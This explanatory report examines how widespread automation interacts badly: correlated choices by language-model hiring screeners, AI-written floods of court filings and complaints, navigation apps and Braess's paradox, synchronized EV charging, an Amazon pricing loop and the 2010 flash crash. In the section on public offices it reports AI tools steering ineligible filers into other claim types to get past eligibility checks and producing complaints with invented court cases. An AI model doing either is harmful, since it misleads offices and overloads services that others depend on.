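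*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that language models agree with one another more than human-resources professionals do when evaluating CVs, and that when models are wrong, their answers are highly correlated. The first finding alone would not be worrying, since accurate screeners should agree. Together, the two findings suggest that employers who use a different model from their competitors gain less independence than they might hope.

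Their own experiments tested whether models can avoid agreeing when they are rewarded for giving different answers. They asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as to name a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching another participant, and others were rewarded for differing. Even with no reward for matching, every model agreed with a copy of itself much more often than people agreed with each other. When matching was rewarded, copies of a model agreed 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. When differing was rewarded, copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

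The models often understood the task, and their written reasoning showed them looking for obscure answers, but copies of the same model tended to choose the same one. Pairing different models or making their output more random reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Telling a model that it was facing an identical copy had little effect. It helped to have the model write a long list of valid answers and then pick one at random.

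Judging applicants is very different from naming cities, but Ballestero and colleagues use a hiring example to show why it matters whether AIs can choose differently from each other. In the example, half of the job seekers are highly productive, and two firms can each hire a quarter of all seekers. Each firm's AI can study either the CVs or the letters, which are equally informative. If the two AIs study different documents, 73% of each firm's workers are highly productive. If they study the same ones, the figure is 69%, compared with 50% for hiring at random. The four-point loss is modest, and each firm could avoid it if its AI reliably chose the documents that the other firm's AI did not.

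Walker notes that automated hiring filters have already led to discrimination lawsuits, including one in California over the screening tools of Workday, a large supplier of personnel software. A biased tool can affect more applicants than a biased recruiter because many companies may use the same tool. In a survey that Walker cites, only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems were not removing qualified people.

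### Better uses of the same technology

Automation could also give more applicants an interview. Employers in Perry's data receive about 291 applications per hire but interview about 12 people for a business role and 18 for a technical one. An AI interviewer could talk to all 291. According to Walker, about 63% of American applicants have already had an AI interview, though 38% say they have walked away from a job because of one. Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026) reports that job seekers in a survey of 2,832 would accept AI interviews if a human reviewed the results and the rules were clear. About half of hiring managers think AI has improved the quality of their candidates, although this is their impression rather than a measurement.

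In the contractor simulation, AI improved matches mostly because it could extract what people wanted from ordinary, untidy text. Its ability to ask follow-up questions added little. This could also help applicants whose experience doesn't fit a standard form, provided employers use AI to understand applications and not just to discard them.

A more ambitious option is to replace separate applications with a central match. In the best-known method, deferred acceptance, seekers rank the jobs they want and employers rank the seekers. A program proposes each seeker to their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the candidate it ranks highest so far and rejects the rest. The program then proposes the rejected seekers to their next choices, and the process repeats until no proposals remain. At the end, no seeker and employer would both prefer each other to the match they got.

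*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared free negotiation with centralized matching methods as ways for language-model agents to find partners, in settings that included a job market. The centralized methods generally produced better and more stable matches. The agents reported their true preferences much more often than people had in comparable experiments.

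Deferred acceptance, which matches job seekers and employers using their rankings of each other, directly addresses the large number of automated applications, because a seeker can rank only one job first no matter how many letters software can write. Employers can therefore infer interest from a high ranking, which they can no longer do from a polished letter. The method does not prevent employers from making the same errors if they use the same model to rank seekers. It also requires employers to hire at the same time and accept the resulting matches, as hospitals do with newly qualified doctors, but most employers have no common hiring date.

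## What happens when people and public offices both automate their paperwork?

People who deal with the state usually can't go elsewhere, as job seekers can when an employer ignores them, because only one office keeps the population register or hears a claim for unfair dismissal. Offices can link their automated systems so tightly that one wrong entry triggers decisions at many of them, and no single office can undo the damage. AI can also make filing so easy that an office falls behind on everybody's cases.

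### One wrong entry

Dutch public bodies take basic facts about residents from a central civil registry. *The digital cage* (Peeters and Widlak, 2018) examines how this arrangement can exclude people from public services. Nouws and colleagues (2022) use the same term for the rigid algorithms and linked records through which automation creates its own reality. In a talk about the later book of the same name, Widlak describes Esther, a model citizen who is abroad too often for work and loses almost everything, from her parking permit to her right to vote.

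The steps might run as follows (the details are invented):

1. Letters to Esther come back unopened, so her municipality records that she has left the country.
2. The registry sends the change to other offices overnight. The parking office cancels her permit, the benefits office stops her allowance and reclaims three months of payments, and the election office takes her off the voters' list.
3. Esther shows the parking office her lease. The clerk believes her but can't change the registry, and a permit reissued by hand disappears when the systems next synchronise.
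4. The municipality finally corrects the entry, but only from that day on. The registry still shows her as absent for the previous three months, so the benefits office's demand stands and she has to contest it separately.

When one office enters an error in a shared record, every later office can apply its own rule correctly and still reach a wrong decision. Like a hiring filter that many employers use, a shared record concentrates the harm from errors on a few people. Its big advantage is that each error needs to be corrected only once. A shared record would be clearly better than separate ones if corrections reversed past decisions as automatically as errors cause them.

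The Dutch government has tended to trust its records. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The Dutch digital infrastructure part 2*, a government advisory council found in 2011 that officials assumed the data were reliable, ignored margins of error and left citizens to deal with the resulting problems. Research from 2018 found that tax law treats key registry data as decisive, even when this means accepting a "fictional state of the facts".

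An office has little reason to check changed records for itself. Suppose a phone call before acting on a change costs €20, and one change in 50 is wrong. A wrong change costs the office €100 in later appeals and the resident €3,000. On average, the call saves the office €2 and the resident €60, so the office doesn't make it. This can go on for years, but the data flow one way and the offices are not responding to one another. The system is badly designed and has many owners, and a legal duty to warn residents and reverse the consequences of errors would fix most of the problem.

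The Dutch childcare benefit scandal was worse. *Administrative exclusion in the infrastructure-level bureaucracy* (Peeters and Widlak, 2023) reports that the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud and then excluded them from benefits. Under an "all-or-nothing" approach, a family could lose its whole allowance over a small shortfall in its paperwork. Nouws and colleagues describe the harm to people who can't get such decisions corrected, including large debts and damage to their mental and physical health.

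In the Dutch fraud scandal, the courts and parliament did not step in as people could normally expect. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) reports a parliamentary inquiry's finding that the highest administrative court approved the approach to fraud for years despite knowing its "disastrous consequences". Parliament had passed the flawed laws behind it and then failed to correct them. Software made a harsh rule faster to apply and harder to contest, but nothing here suggests an arms race between programs. The committee warned that many errors remained in the system and that another scandal could easily happen.

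### How many more people are filing?

When people and public offices both automate their paperwork, each can change what they do in response to the other. The most thorough count comes from *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), which examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in American federal courts, excluding those of prisoners. For about two decades, roughly 11% of cases had a party without a lawyer. The share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, when there were 41,490 such cases, compared with an earlier average of 23,210 a year. Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers, mostly in fields such as civil rights and consumer credit, where the main task at the start is to write a well-organised account of what happened. Patent and securities cases barely changed.

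To find out whether AI was involved, Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector on 200 randomly selected complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The sample includes lawyers' complaints and underrepresents people without lawyers, who may use AI more. But someone who used AI to write a complaint might have filed one anyway.

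Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts suggests in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that consumer debt and defaults may also be driving people to court. Filings by people without lawyers rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, a period that includes the Great Recession, but the recent rise is about 79%. One would also expect debt to produce more defendants without lawyers, and their number fell. Hardship probably explains only a small part of the recent rise.

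Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, has better evidence about who uses AI. It received a little over 30,000 cases a year until around 2023 and 44,075 in 2024–25, according to Dynamic Business. By the end of April 2026, with two months of the financial year left, it had almost matched that total (Fair Work Commission, *General Manager statement*, 2026). The tribunal's president, Adam Hatcher, first inferred the role of AI from the style of the applications and from the number of dismissal claims, which had followed the state of the labour market until about the time AI tools became popular (Hatcher, *President's statement*, 2026). Wider powers for the tribunal might also have brought in more cases, but HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* reports that Hatcher attributes the increase to traditional types of claim.

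The commission then paid for a study in which about 40% of surveyed applicants reported using AI (Wolters Kluwer, *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases*, 2026). Tribunal members put the figure closer to 50% (Shannon and Rothfield, *Drowning in dismissal claims*, 2026). The tribunal's workload grew by about 70% in three years, so about 41% of today's cases are additional (0.7 divided by 1.7). If 40% of applicants use AI, then by this rough estimate it can explain the entire increase only if almost none of them would have applied without it. For AI to be the principal cause, as Hatcher says it is, just over half of them must be people who would not have applied without it. That is plausible but unproven, and the survey covered only dismissal-related claims.

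Complaint-handling bodies also report steep rises in complaints, though the evidence about AI's role is usually weaker. The counts below come from the European Ombudsman, Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*, and two articles in Local Government Lawyer, one on the UK's information regulator and one on England's ombudsman for councils and social care.

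| Complaints to | Year before | Latest year | Basis for linking the rise to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Ombudsman | 2,264 | 3,490 | The office believes AI tools recommend it to people |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | 555 | 2,725 | The supervisor's own assessment |
| UK information regulator (data protection only) | 42,300 | 76,700 | None given |
| English local government ombudsman | about 20,800 | 27,625 | None given |

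Complaints about English councils, shown in the last row, rose by a third. The ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, attributes this to a widening gap between what people expect of public services and what they receive (Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *News from the Ombudsman*, 2026). Some of the growth elsewhere may have the same cause. British ombudsmen as a group do not fully understand what drives demand, according to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape*.

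Requests for official information have also reached record levels in British central government, as Markson (2026) reports in *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*. The evidence that AI is involved here comes from what staff tell the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Recognising AI writing by eye is uncertain. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) lists very formal language, a rigid structure and repeated phrases among the signs, but an anxious person writing to the authorities might produce all three without AI.

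### What a few more cases do to a queue

Suppose an office can close 1,000 cases a week. Cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of work. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server, the average time in weeks from arrival to closure is

1/(capacity − arrivals).

With 950 arrivals a week, the delay is 1/50 of a week, or 0.02 weeks. With 990 arrivals, it is 1/10, or 0.1 weeks. A 4% rise in arrivals makes the delay five times as long because an office with so little spare capacity takes a long time to recover from each busy spell. At 1,050 arrivals, the backlog grows by 50 cases a week. After a year it stands at 2,600 cases, and a new case waits about 2.6 weeks. If arrivals then fall back to 950, clearing the backlog takes roughly another year.

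Economists call this kind of loss congestion. More requests reach a limited resource than it can serve, at first only in busy spells and then all the time. Each filer feels very little of the delay they cause. When 990 cases arrive each week, one more case a week adds about ten weeks of waiting in total, but its own filer waits only a tenth of a week.

Longer filings can make a backlog grow, just as more filings can. Suppose an office that can close 1,000 cases a week receives 950. If each case takes 10% more work, the office can close only about 909, and the backlog grows by 41 a week. At South Africa's financial ombudsman, complaints that used to take a paragraph or two now sometimes run to 150 or 200 pages, often with invented court cases that staff have to look up (The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud’s desk*).

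Britain's information regulator is overloaded, whatever the cause. In 2025–26 it responded to 27.4% of data protection complaints within 90 days, against a target of 80%. The share it handled within six months fell from 98% to 69%.

American federal courts have not slowed down in this way. Shah and Levy found that they resolved about the same share of cases within 180 days as before the pandemic. Total civil filings have risen by only about 14%, so the courts may have had enough spare capacity to absorb the increase. But in cases where someone lacks a lawyer, the average number of docket entries (such as motions, responses and orders) in the first 180 days rose from 16.9 to 23.3. If judges handle more documents in the same time, they may be giving each one less attention, and case durations would not show this.

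### How offices respond, and how filers adapt

Few offices expect to get more staff, though that would be the obvious answer. John Edwards, then Britain's information commissioner, said that increasing resources as fast as complaints were growing would not be "sustainable or responsible", as Decision Marketing's *Complaints soar but ICO insists ‘we won’t react to noise’* reports. Instead, offices have mostly changed how they take in cases.

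The Fair Work Commission has gone further than most. Since 20 October 2026, it has required people who use AI to prepare documents to say so and confirm that they have checked the contents (*Use of AI in Commission cases*, 2026). If they don't, the tribunal can disregard the documents, dismiss the case or order them to pay the other side's costs. It plans to take nearly all dismissal claims through an online portal and is considering an AI voice agent for its helpline. In a pilot, its staff contact the parties within about 14 days to try to settle the dispute informally, often before the employer has filed a response. A bill introduced in June 2026 would let the tribunal decide some cases without a hearing if both sides agree, and require people with a record of hopeless claims to ask permission before filing again.

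Filters like these work until filers learn to get past them. Suppose 1,050 cases a week reach the office in the queue example, and an automated eligibility questionnaire turns away 200. The remaining 850 each take 0.007 weeks on average. If filers' AI tools then get 120 of the 200 through as another type of claim, the office receives 970 cases a week and the average time rises fivefold, to 0.033 weeks. The office then has a reason to tighten the questionnaire.

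In Australia, the commission's research found that AI tools direct people who are not eligible to claim unfair dismissal towards "general protections" claims, which allege that an employer acted for a forbidden reason. Filers have therefore already adapted to the old eligibility rules, but it is too early to know how they will respond to the new ones. If they adapt to these too, neither side will be able to back down alone, because an office that drops its checks will be flooded with claims and a person who gives up AI will face a stricter process without help.

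Requests for clarification can lead to more automated paperwork. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* notes that people who use AI to read and answer an office's letters can produce long, complex emails that take staff time to understand. Harris (2026) reports in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* that some paid representatives have replied to a six-page provisional decision from Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service with more than 200 pages of AI-generated text.

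Reana Steyn, who heads the South African ombudsman's office, says that financial firms also use AI to reply to complaints, which adds to the office's workload. This is the clearest example of systems responding to each other. It resembles the billing contest between hospitals and insurers, except that a public office has to read both sides' output. In American courts, docket entries also rose from 18.2 to 22.5 per case when everyone had a lawyer. Shah and Levy find that both sides are producing more at once, but not that either is reacting to the other, and easier drafting alone could explain the increase.

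The European complaints mostly reflect a fault in AI tools rather than an equilibrium, because a chatbot that directed people to the right office would immediately help its own user. AI tools send people to the European Ombudsman, which has set up a taskforce to reduce complaints about matters outside its remit (Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman*, 2026). The data protection supervisor rejects most of the complaints it receives as inadmissible.

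### Who gets in and who is shut out

An increase in valid claims is not a harm. If the 100 additional cases in the queue example, from 950 to 1,050, come from people who were owed money and used to give up, then the queue was short in earlier years because those people didn't apply. Raising capacity to 1,100 cases a week brings the delay back to 0.02 weeks. The extra capacity costs money, as do the payments themselves, but few would call it a waste to pay people what the law already entitles them to.

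AI seems to help some people who would otherwise struggle. Harris reports that it helps people overcome language and literacy barriers and lets some vulnerable customers explain complicated experiences more clearly. In *What does the FWC's new AI guidance mean?*, McNamara (2026) reports that a worker in Australia used AI to build a successful case without a lawyer.

The American results also give little support to the idea that most of the new cases have no merit. Judges dismissed 63% of the cases that involved a party without a lawyer and ended within 180 days, compared with 60% before. Settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, so hundreds more people each quarter may have obtained something, though not every settlement is a good one. Outright wins remained below 1%. *The New Pro Se* (2026), which examined about 2.8 million filings, found a similar rise in people suing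 without lawyers, but no clear improvement in their legal success. The growth also did not clearly come from the poorer groups that reformers most want to help.

Measures against the flood of filings can exclude the wrong people. Suppose filing costs $200. Someone with a 60% chance of recovering $300 expects $180 and doesn't file. Someone with a 2% chance of winning $20,000 expects $400 and files. The fee keeps out the stronger claim because less money is at stake. American federal courts charge $405, although they can waive the fee for people who cannot afford it, and the number of cases still rose sharply. Orders to pay the other side's costs target weak claims more directly, and the law firm Ashurst advises Australian employers to seek them against people who pursue hopeless AI-drafted cases. But such orders may also frighten people who have a good case and cannot judge its strength.

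Online-only filing is hard on people who are uncomfortable with computers. About 5% of the South African ombudsman's complaints come from people over 85. The Australian tribunal will make exceptions for accessibility, but people have to know to ask. The blogger Azhdarchid worries in *Imagining the Car but not the Traffic Jam* that if agencies raise their standards for public benefits applications because AI agents write most of them, people without an agent will fall further behind. No data yet show this happening.

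A better approach is to make long documents pointless. Ireland's Office of the Ombudsman, in *Policy on the Use of AI tools to prepare material*, asks people to describe what happened clearly and simply, in their own words. A short form with a word limit would go further. Like the cap on filings in the billing example, it would keep the amount the office reads the same, however easy writing became. People with complicated cases would need a way to add more when a caseworker asked for it.

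Automated eligibility checks are especially dangerous for someone like Esther, whom the civil registry wrongly lists as no longer living in the country. If an office handles a flood of complaints by checking each sender against the registry, it will automatically reject her complaint about the error. The complaint would stay blocked unless a person with the authority to overrule the registry read it.

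## How do automated systems cause jams, demand spikes and runaway prices?

A backlog at a public office grows because more cases arrive than the staff can close, but traffic can slow down without any more cars, because of how drivers divide themselves between routes. An app that finds each driver the fastest route can make this worse. Home devices that all look for cheap electricity can similarly cause demand spikes on the grid, and automated sellers and traders can set off runaway loops in prices.

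### A free road that costs everyone 15 minutes

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess noticed that a new road can slow down all the traffic. In the standard example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End every morning, through either A or B. The stretches from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The stretches from A to End and from Start to B are wide and always take 45 minutes.

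If 2,000 drivers take each route, every journey takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes. Nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium.

Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to drive. The first driver to use it travels on both narrow stretches, avoids both wide ones and arrives after about 40 minutes. Others follow. Once all 4,000 use the link, each narrow stretch takes 40 minutes and the journey takes 80, which is 15 minutes longer than before the link opened. A driver who went back to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody does.

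The cause is an externality. On a narrow stretch with 4,000 cars, each car adds a hundredth of a minute to everyone else's journey, or about 40 minutes in total. Drivers take into account only the 40 minutes they spend there themselves, not the delay they cause others.

For quantities to be minimized, such as travel time, the price of anarchy is the total in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest attainable total. This is the inverse of the ratio used in the hiring example. The lowest attainable average here is 64.7 minutes, which occurs when exactly 500 drivers use the link and take 45 minutes each, while the other 3,500 take 67.5. The price of anarchy is 80/64.7, or about 1.24.

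Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that this ratio never exceeds 4/3 if travel times rise linearly with traffic, however large the network. An example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou reaches this limit. Suppose 1,000 drivers can choose between a wide road that always takes 60 minutes and a narrow one that takes 0.06 minutes for each car on it. The narrow road is never slower, so they all choose it, and the trip takes 60 minutes. If half took each road, the average would be 45 minutes, so the ratio is 60/45, or 4/3.

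Delays on a nearly full road rise much faster than linearly, so the limit is less reassuring than it looks. If the narrow road's travel time rose with the fourth power of the traffic, again reaching 60 minutes with all 1,000 cars, the best arrangement would put about 669 cars on it. This would cut the average from 60 minutes to 28, so the price of anarchy would be about 2.15.

Some road closures fit Braess's paradox. Traffic around Seoul sped up after the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway, and congestion in the area fell when New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990. These cases don't prove the paradox, because people also give up trips when a road disappears, which could explain the improvement. After a fire destroyed a bridge in Rouen in 2012, traffic on the other bridges rose, but fewer cars crossed the river overall.

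### What happens when everybody has the app

Drivers can overuse a shortcut only if they know about it. Suppose that in Braess's example only drivers with a navigation app know about the shortcut, and the rest split evenly between the two old routes.

| Drivers with the app | Their journey (minutes) | Journey without the app | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
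| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

A driver always travels faster with the app than without it, so everyone has a reason to install it. Trips get longer from the start for drivers who don't have it. The average trip gets very slightly shorter at first, but beyond 1,000 users it is longer than before the link opened. A company can't fix this alone, because if its app hid the link from one driver while all the others used it, that driver would arrive five minutes later.

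In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) found a comparable pattern in simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome. They took trips from GPS records and routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, then raised the share of cars following one service's advice from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. The other cars took roughly the fastest route, with random deviations to represent drivers' incomplete knowledge.

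In heavy traffic, a moderate number of users reduced carbon dioxide emissions in all three cities. What happened after that depended on the city:

- In Florence, the benefit was largest when 70–80% of cars followed the advice, then shrank.
- In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services were still cutting emissions by 19–22% when every car used them.
- In Rome, the best share was between 20% and 70%, depending on the service. At high adoption, emissions rose above the level without any navigation service, by up to 9.1% with Bing Maps and 2.2% with Google Maps.

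Spare capacity probably explains the difference. In Florence the services moved cars to a main road that was only moderately busy, while in Rome they sent cars to roads that were already full. TomTom's "eco" option, which accounts for fuel consumption, followed the same pattern. Using several services at once didn't help much either, because their recommended routes overlapped by 76% on average.

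There is also clearer evidence that navigation apps can help. Cornacchia and colleagues cite a Google Maps simulation of Salt Lake City in which its routing cut travel times by an average of 6.5%. In their own simulations of light traffic, every navigation service reduced emissions in Florence and Milan. The apps seem to help until many drivers follow similar advice on roads with little room left, so it would be wrong to conclude that they generally make traffic worse.

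Total travel time also doesn't count the effects on people who live along the route. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) describes how navigation apps send long-distance traffic down local roads, sometimes to save almost no time. The traffic brings residents noise, pollution and danger outside schools, and local authorities have to pay for repairs. The press often reports these complaints, but the paper doesn't measure how common the problems are.

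In the Italian simulations, by contrast, full adoption of TomTom's fastest-route service concentrated traffic on major roads. Across the cities, motorways and main roads make up about 6% of the network, but their share of emissions rose with adoption, in Florence from 18% to 36%. This harms people who live beside main roads but benefits those on quiet streets. However, Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes based on typical traffic, not live conditions, so their results leave out cases where a jam on the main road makes an app send cars through a village. Apps may well move ordinary traffic to main roads and divert it into side streets when those roads are jammed. Testing this in the field would be hard, because a navigation company sees only its own users and nobody can repeat the same morning without the app.

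When one company directs many drivers, its rules can determine whether those who use AI agents gain at other people's expense. Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, simulated 500 ride-hailing drivers in Manhattan, with language models making decisions to maximise a driver's own income. The platform offered idle drivers money to move, either to areas where requests had just gone unserved or to areas where it forecast demand. When only some drivers used an AI agent, those drivers mostly took fares from the rest under the first policy, but under the forecasting policy they served passengers who would otherwise have gone without a ride.

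### When every charger picks the same hour

Night-time electricity is cheap because few people want it. Software that moves car charging or heating into the night saves its owner money and relieves the evening peak, but it can create a new peak if everybody's software schedules devices for the same time. In *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, Chiodo and Müller (2025) imagine several electricity companies that each control their customers' devices and each calculate that 2am is the quietest time, so all the devices switch on together. British grid operators already see a similar surge when viewers put the kettle on at the end of a popular television programme. They can prepare for that surge by checking the TV schedule, but there is no such schedule for smart devices.

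This argument is based on plausible behaviour, not on an actual blackout. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) also relies on a constructed scenario, in which trading agents on a smart grid follow one another. Neither work establishes how large the risk is on a real grid, but simple arithmetic shows why engineers take it seriously.

Suppose a million cars each need three hours of charging at 7 kilowatts, and electricity is cheap from 10pm to 6am. If every charger starts at 10pm, demand jumps by 7 gigawatts, then drops by the same amount at 1am. Spread evenly over the eight hours, the same charging would need only 2.6 gigawatts. The spike is an equilibrium because no owner gains by starting later, but no owner loses either, as long as the car is ready by morning. This coordination failure is an easier problem than Braess's road, where a driver who avoids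 the link arrives later.

Britain's remedy is to make chargers start at random moments. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, in force since June 2022, apply to chargers sold for homes and workplaces. By default, a charger must wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before starting or changing power. The maximum delay must be remotely adjustable, up to 1,800 seconds. According to *United Kingdom*, a guide to the charging rules by the law firm Bird & Bird, the delay is required because chargers that all switch at once could destabilise the grid.

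With a million chargers and random delays of up to ten minutes, demand rises by about 12 megawatts a second instead of 7 gigawatts at once. The delay gives power stations and batteries time to respond, but it doesn't lower the peak, because after ten minutes every car is charging and demand has risen by the same 7 gigawatts. If the chargers picked random start times between 10pm and 3am, the peak would be 4.2 gigawatts and every car would still be full by 6am.

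The regulations contribute to the problem that the random delay addresses. By default, chargers must avoid peak hours, which *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* define as 8–11am and 4–10pm on weekdays. A car plugged in after work may therefore wait until 10pm to charge, along with many others. Owners can cancel the random delay, but most have little reason to, because the car is parked all night and they would save only five minutes on average.

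Randomness helps because identical devices with the same information would otherwise make the same choices. Random numbers let them choose differently without communicating, and could likewise keep AI agents from overloading a server with simultaneous requests.

Randomness also prevents overreaction. Suppose 100 home batteries can charge at 2am or 3am, and each charges in whichever hour was less crowded the night before. If 60 charged at 2am and 40 at 3am, all 100 will charge at 3am the next night, then at 2am the night after, and keep alternating. If instead each battery in the crowded hour switches with a probability of one in six, about ten of the 60 move and the two hours are roughly even the next night.

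### A $23.7 million book about flies

The batteries never settle, but no more than 100 of them can operate in the same hour, whereas a price has no natural limit. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes what a biology laboratory found when it wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones at well over a million dollars each.

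Eisen kept watching the page and worked out the rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, presumably to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and meant to buy profnath's copy if anyone placed an order, so it needed a margin.

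Each daily round multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they rise 26.8% a day. (Chiodo and Müller give profnath's multiplier as 0.9963, which would mean 26.6%, but the prices Eisen noted fit 0.9983.) At that rate, a price doubles roughly every three days and rises from $100 to $23.7 million in 52 days. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April 2011, eight rounds after Eisen saw it at $3,536,675.57.

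The two programs had no equilibrium, because there was no price at which both would have stopped. Prices rise without limit when the product of the two multipliers is above 1, and fall towards zero when it is below 1. A price cap would have created an equilibrium. With a maximum of $200, bordeebook would have stayed at $200 and profnath at $199.66, still far more than the $35.54 price of a used copy.

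On 19 April profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook soon followed with $134.97. But the loop continued, and by 23 April the price was back up to $237.19 (Anderson, 2011, *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*). By the test used for the booking assistants, this is a fault rather than a trap, because either seller could have improved its chance of selling a book by setting a sensible price, whatever the other's program did.

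### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices fell by about 9% and recovered almost completely, all within 36 minutes. The official account is the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which staff of the futures regulator (CFTC) and the securities regulator (SEC) wrote together. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The steps were as follows, in New York time:

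1. At 2:32pm, in an already nervous market, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and resells very quickly, bought some of these contracts. So did arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. They bought E-minis and sold shares, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market.
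3. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total, so they soon had to resell. Reselling adds to trading volume, and a program that follows volume then sells faster. If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, 9% is 1,800. If traders pass the same contracts on once more, volume is 40,000 and the program sells 3,600, although no new investor has arrived to buy them.
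4. By 2:45pm the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained, less than 1% of the number early that day.
5. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices then stabilised and began to recover.
6. Many individual shares and funds kept falling. Small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price drops to a set level, found hardly any buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00pm, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

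In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined E-mini transactions from that day and the three days before. They identified 16 high-frequency accounts and found that these traded in the same way during the crash as they had before it. These accounts usually got rid of contracts quickly, and shortly before the halt they sold about 2,000 while prices fell further. Long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy, and the high-frequency accounts were far too small to absorb the difference.

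The study supports the official account but isn't independent of it. Its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the report drew partly on an early version of their paper.

Others dispute the role of the mutual fund. The data company Nanex argued that the fund never placed orders for immediate execution and only waited for buyers, which would make it harder to blame for pushing the price down. But a study by Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best available price. The study also suggested that the usual link between the prices of E-minis and an S&P 500 fund may have broken down.

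One trader also placed large orders intending to cancel them, a form of manipulation called spoofing. Chiodo and Müller say this partly triggered the crash. The data used by Kirilenko and colleagues can't show whether it did, because they include only completed trades, not cancelled orders. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit". That seems right. There is good evidence that selling overwhelmed traders who had little capacity to hold contracts, but much less agreement about how much each party contributed.

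During the five-second halt, traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, and the market reopened with an auction, so buyers had a chance to arrive before the next sale. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) quotes the regulators' staff as concluding that a pause gives traders time to reassess their strategies and lets algorithms reset. Individual shares, which had no such coordinated pause, were still falling after the E-mini had started to recover. This contrast supports the regulators' view, though it isn't a controlled experiment.

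In June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute trading pauses for large companies' shares when their price moved 10% within five minutes. From 2013, exchanges replaced these with price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent average price and pause trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. Such limits stop a price fall from causing further falls, but they can't make a badly written program safe. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes after a technician forgot to copy new code to a server, and that server kept repeating orders it had already completed.

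### Crashes that everyone notices and jams that nobody does

Darius and colleagues distinguish sudden disasters from slow, large-scale erosion. The patterns in this section differ in much the same way, and the most spectacular ones don't necessarily harm ordinary people the most.

| | How long it lasts | Who can see it | Cost to ordinary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jam from route advice | Potentially every working day | Drivers see the delay but not its cause | Lost time, plus noise and danger for residents |
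| Simultaneous charging | Minutes to hours, perhaps every night | The grid operator, at once | A share of grid costs, and in the worst case a blackout |
| Book-price loop | Weeks | Anyone who opens the page | Almost none, since nobody has to buy |
| Flash crash | 36 minutes | Everyone in the market | Heavy losses for those who sold at the bottom |

People can lose a lot of money in a crash. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the earlier price. If a stop-loss order sold someone's $10,000 of shares at half price, the trade stood, and that person lost $5,000 even though the price recovered minutes later.

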